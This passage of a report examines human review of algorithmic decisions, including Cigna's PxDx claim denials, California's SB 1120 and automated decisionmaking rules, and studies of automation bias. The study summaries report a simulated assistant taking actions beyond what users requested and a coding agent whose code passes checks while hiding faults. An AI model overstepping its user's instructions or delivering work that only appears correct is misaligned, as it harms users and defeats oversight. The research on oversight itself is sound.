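One of the three remaining patients withdrew in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Of the two left, only Samantha Dababneh still has a claim based on the California statute. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, gives the latest timetable. The two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients to seek permission to sue on behalf of a wider class, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. By the time of the filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

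The California defendants are two Cigna companies. No doctor who signed the letters is a named defendant, nor is any executive who designed or approved the system.

### What SB 1120 requires of a clinician

California responded to insurers' growing use of such software with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", to deny a request as medically unnecessary. This requirement was already law when the Cigna patients relied on the same wording in their lawsuit, and PxDx had operated for years while it was in force.

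The law's new provisions cover AI, algorithms and other software tools, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. An insurer would therefore gain little by denying that its system is an algorithm. Software can assist with a review, but a qualified professional must make the decision. AGORA's *California SB 1120* adds that insurers using AI must meet requirements on clinical criteria, discrimination, transparency and auditing.

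Senator Becker's office, which promoted the bill, quoted the president of the California Medical Association as saying that AI "should never replace the expertise and compassion of a trained physician". But Cigna's doctors had not been replaced. They still signed the denial letters, so a law that only prohibited replacing them might have changed very little.

SB 1120 appears to require more than a signature. OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* describes a clinician "who has reviewed a consumer's medical history and other records". The lawyers Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, also read it as requiring a clinician to review and decide each case, with clear documentation of how. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would find it very hard to meet that standard. It is less clear whether opening each file for 30 seconds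 would be enough, because the law sets no minimum time.

### Similar laws in other states

The insurance broker NFP says other states have considered similar laws. It also cites a US Senate committee report that linked AI claims software to a surge in denials of post-hospital care.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and cannot rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The individual review requirement rules out batch signing, such as approving 50 denials with one click.

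Texas's Senate Bill 815 prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". It restricts the software more tightly than Arizona's law but is less specific about how a doctor should examine the claim. An insurer might argue that a system like PxDx only sorts claims and that the doctor makes the whole decision, but that argument would be weak if the doctor had seen only the sorting result.

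### How a regulator could tell

A regulator could start with the calculation above, because Cigna already recorded in monthly scorecards how many PxDx cases each medical director handled. A result of ten seconds per denial would leave little need for further investigation.

If the answer is four minutes, the regulator also needs computer logs showing whether the doctor opened each file and whether they signed claims one at a time or in batches. It also needs a count of the flagged claims that the doctor decided to pay. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved and how many it sent to doctors for denial.

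Insurers could manipulate some of these records, for example by having software open each file for 30 seconds while the doctor did something else. The written reasons are harder to fake. A regulator could take 100 denials and have an independent doctor compare the reasons with the patients' records. Someone still has to read the reasons critically. The second letter to van Terheyden referred to his records, but its reasoning was circular.

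Regulators can do this only if they know a system exists. When a reporter described PxDx to the Maryland Insurance Administration, it replied that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. By then Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade.

### California's three conditions

California also has a more general definition of human involvement, in its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology. The technology counts as automated if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. It does not substantially replace a human if someone is properly involved in the decision. As Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, sets out, that person must:

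- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, and "any other information that is relevant";
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions overlap considerably with the ICO's factors for meaningful involvement, and they do not set a minimum time for each case either. The definition does not depend on whether the technology is AI. The California Privacy Protection Agency declined to put AI back into the definition, explaining in *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, that the rules already cover AI that replaces human decisions.

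The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that use automated decisionmaking technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for that technology. A business that adopts it after that date must comply before using it, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* lists consumers' new rights to get information about a business's use of the technology and to opt out of it.

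A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions avoids these duties. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception and expects relatively senior people to do the reviewing. Seniority alone would not be enough, since Cigna's reviewers were doctors and one had been a medical director there for more than 30 years.

### Cigna's reviews against the three conditions

The regulations may not apply to a health insurer's refusal to pay. The definition of a significant decision, as quoted by PYMNTS, covers lending, housing, education, employment and "healthcare services", but does not mention insurance. Cigna says its PxDx reviews take place after treatment and do not deny anyone care. The reviews are still a useful test of the definition of human involvement, because people disagree about what the doctors did.

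| Condition | On the former employees' account | On Cigna's account |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how to interpret the output | Probably, since a flag meant that the test and diagnosis did not match | Yes |
| Reviews the output and other relevant information | No, because the doctor never opened the file | Arguably, because the doctor checked the codes, the coverage policy and basic claim details |
| Has authority to change the decision | Yes on paper, though the doctors signed in bulk | Yes, because the doctor could approve or deny the claim |

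The result depends on the second condition. Cigna could argue that a patient's history is not relevant when the only problem is a mismatched code. Van Terheyden's case suggests otherwise, since the independent reviewer used his medical record to show that the test was necessary. Even if codes and policies were enough, ten seconds is very little time for a doctor to compare a claim with a medical policy.

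The loan reviewer clearly fails the third condition because they cannot reverse a refusal. Cigna's doctors had the authority and professional training that the loan reviewer lacks, but they apparently did not have the file or the time to read it. A regulator that checked only job descriptions and qualifications would have found the problem at the bank but not at Cigna.

Proposed wording in California's risk assessment rules on evaluating the need for human involvement might have helped, but the California Privacy Protection Agency deleted it, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The regulations are much stricter about cybersecurity audits. An executive who is directly responsible for compliance and has enough knowledge and authority must certify under penalty of perjury that the business completed the audit, and give their name and title.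 The agency could ask any business that relies on the human involvement exception for a similar certificate stating how many decisions each reviewer made and how many hours they had to make them.

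## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Cigna's doctors couldn't catch mistakes in files they didn't open. Rules that require human review are based on the assumption that a reviewer with the file, enough time and the power to change the result would do better. Researchers have tested that assumption with lenders, doctors, programmers and ordinary users of AI agents. Reviewers sometimes caught most of the errors and sometimes very few, and those who missed errors were often confident in their work.

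### Green's and Elish's warnings

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that called for human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive and a discussion paper from the Australian Human Rights Commission, emphasised human discretion or intervention. The other seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful".

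Green found little evidence that people could do what any of these policies required. They tended to defer to algorithms, and when they overrode them, they often made the result worse. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode the recommendations of risk assessment tools, but often to detain people the tools had recommended releasing. Green's explanation is that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

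Green also argued that a promise of human oversight can make a flawed tool look safe enough to use. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Green thought that if officials trust a tool only if staff override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. He wanted agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

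*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when a technological system fails, which protects the system. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Elish saw a similar risk of blame falling on the safety driver in the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

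The bank's case reviewer could easily end up in the same position after approving every refusal under a cut-off score that other people chose. Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the wrong person, but they do not measure how often reviewers miss errors. Green drew on experiments that measured this, but his conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms now looks a little too sweeping.

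### Lenders and recruiters with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is similar to the loan example. The Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well at sums or paid back more money.

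Some participants decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The participants were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those who used the biased AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

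The professionals often disagreed with the AI, but their decisions still reflected its prejudice. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The researchers call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion, and distinguish it from automation bias.

In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for this design, though the participants saw only six facts about each applicant. A lender who could check an applicant's payslips would have more evidence for rejecting a bad recommendation.

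### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical trials show more directly how wrong AI answers affect experts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

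The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions offered to half of the doctors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group offered sound suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so the gap on the three cases with flawed suggestions was probably closer to 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss may have been larger still among those who read a flawed suggestion.

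These doctors evidently showed automation bias despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The EU AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and these doctors had more preparation for that than most reviewers are likely to get.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. A reviewer who has seen a loan tool get things right for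 months may trust it just as much.

AI help raised other doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. After answering each one, they saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

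When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, but the result is a concern for anyone who plans to make a loan tool safer by attaching reasons to each refusal.

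### What helped the doctors

A promising way to limit automation bias is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians did this, so we can't tell from their results how much difference it made. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who got the AI's opinion first and doctors who got it second both did better than those with conventional resources, so the order may matter less than people hope. But answering first leaves a record of the reviewer's independent judgment, which would let a bank see how often its tool changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was an improvement.

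Warnings about particular cases have better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in the 2025 trial, three of the six suggestions contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each suggestion. The researchers derived both the rating and the traffic light from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

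A bank could use a second model in the same way, to flag refusals that deserve a closer look. This would work only if the two models made different mistakes. If both had learned to treat uneven pay as a sign of risk, the second model would not flag the nurse's refusal, and the reviewer might spend even less time on it.

The form of an AI's explanation also affects how well reviewers catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. This may be because radiologists can check each step of the reasoning against the scan but have little to check in a list.

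The most reassuring result comes from a randomised crossover trial of pathologists, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). The pathologists became less accurate after using it in 32 observations, of which only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. They were doing familiar work and could judge the evidence for themselves. The AI also made so few errors that even careless pathologists would have had few chances to adopt one.

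### Checking an AI agent's work

Someone reviewing an AI agent's finished work has to work out what might be wrong with something they did not make. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden fault.

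The participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test.

Much of that checking could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a fault but did not realise what it meant.

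Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the fault, which weakens the evidence that longer reviews catch more faults. Skill also seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only a few people.

Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could explain part of the improvement. Alertness seemed to fade quickly. Right after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults, but with one trouble-free task in between, they fixed only one of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group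 had only six people.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

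In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions and people decided on the other ten. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so a shorter queue did not make them more careful. This is mild evidence against expecting too much from fewer approval checkpoints, though 18 decisions are unlikely to tire anyone as 400 would. Some participants may also have approved an unrequested action because they liked it. Among those who reviewed every action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

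*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

None of these detection rates can be assumed to hold in a bank. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. In the two trials with planted medical errors, half of the suggestions some doctors saw were wrong. That error rate would be very poor for a real product and might have put them on guard. But the patients were invented, and people may try harder when a wrong answer could hurt someone.

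### How many wrong refusals get through

A bank can estimate the effect of its human review from four numbers: the number of cases, the share the tool gets wrong (the error rate), the share of those errors that reviewers correct (the detection rate), and the share of correct results that reviewers wrongly change.

*Errors that pass = cases × error rate × (1 − detection rate)*

*Wrongful overrides = cases × (1 − error rate) × wrongful override rate*

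In the loan example, the reviewer cannot reverse a refusal, so the detection rate is zero in practice, however carefully they read. Suppose the bank lets the reviewer reverse refusals and gives them the full file. Suppose also that 10% of the 1,000 weekly refusals are wrong, and that the reviewer corrects 40% of those but wrongly reverses 5% of the sound ones. The last two figures are close to what Dissanayake and colleagues and Yan measured, but in very different tasks, so they are only illustrative.

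The reviewer misses 60 of the 100 wrong refusals (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60) and corrects the other 40. But the reviewer also approves 45 loans that the tool was right to refuse (1,000 × 0.90 × 0.05). The bank now makes 105 mistakes a week on these files, compared with 100 without any review.

The review can still be useful, because the two kinds of mistake do different harm. A wrongful refusal might leave the nurse without a car she needs for work, and a wrongful approval might leave someone with a debt they can't repay. A combined total hides this difference, so the bank should report the two separately.

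The formula also shows how much Green's advice to fix the tool could help. If the reviewer improved enough to correct 70% of wrong refusals, 30 would still go out. If the bank instead halved the tool's error rate and the reviewer stayed the same, 30 would also go out. Doing both would reduce the number to 15. In every case, the reviewer sees only refusals, so loans the tool wrongly approves go through unchecked.

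### Why the override rate can mislead

Regulators and managers often look at the override rate, the share of a tool's decisions that reviewers change, because it is easy to collect. In the example, the reviewer reverses 40 wrong refusals and 45 sound ones, an override rate of 8.5%. But this rate depends on the error rate, the detection rate and the wrongful override rate, all of which are unknown. Very different combinations of the three can produce the same override rate, as with these two invented banks.

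| Out of 1,000 refusals | Accurate tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals reversed | 8 | 8 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 8% |
| Sound refusals reversed by mistake | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals that go out | 2 | 92 |

A high override rate can be just as misleading. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often overrode the AI and still discriminated. Green criticised guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. If a bank set its reviewers an override target of 5%, they could meet it by reversing 50 of every 1,000 refusals at random. If one refusal in ten was wrong, they would on average approve five good applicants and make 45 bad loans.

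Reviewers' own assessments of their work are no better a guide, since the programmers were so confident about faults they had missed. Very short review times can show that a review isn't real, as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds did, but a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file may be checking the wrong thing.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

The bank could measure how often its reviewers catch wrong refusals by adding known examples to their queue. These could be the files of past applicants whose refusals experienced lenders have since found to be wrong, with the identifying details changed. Adding refusals known to be correct would show how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. To measure the tool's own error rate, the experienced lenders could recheck a random sample of its refusals.

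Planting more files gives a more precise estimate of the reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches eight out of ten, the true rate could reasonably be anything from about 45% to 97%. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to roughly 71% to 87%. The bank should spread the files over several months, because a sudden run of obvious mistakes would alert the reviewer and make the detection rate look higher than it is in an ordinary week. It also has to make sure that no planted file leads to a real letter or loan.

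The override rate can then serve as a check on the tests. Suppose the tests give an error rate of 10%, a detection rate of 80% and a wrongful override rate of 0.5%. The reviewer should then reverse about 85 of every 1,000 refusals. If the reviewer reverses only ten, something is wrong with the tests. The planted files may be too easy, or the reviewer may have learned to recognise them.

The gains after feedback in the coding experiment suggest that planted errors can also help reviewers improve if someone tells them what they missed. Using a tool for longer may not be enough. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after repeated use and an explanation of how it worked. The researchers want the EU AI Act to make tests of human oversight compulsory.

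The test results should go to the executive who owns the tool as well as to the reviewer's manager. If a reviewer with two minutes per file catches four planted errors out of 50, the bank should see how many they catch with 20 minutes and all the documents before disciplining them. Otherwise, the test would become another way of blaming the person with the least control.
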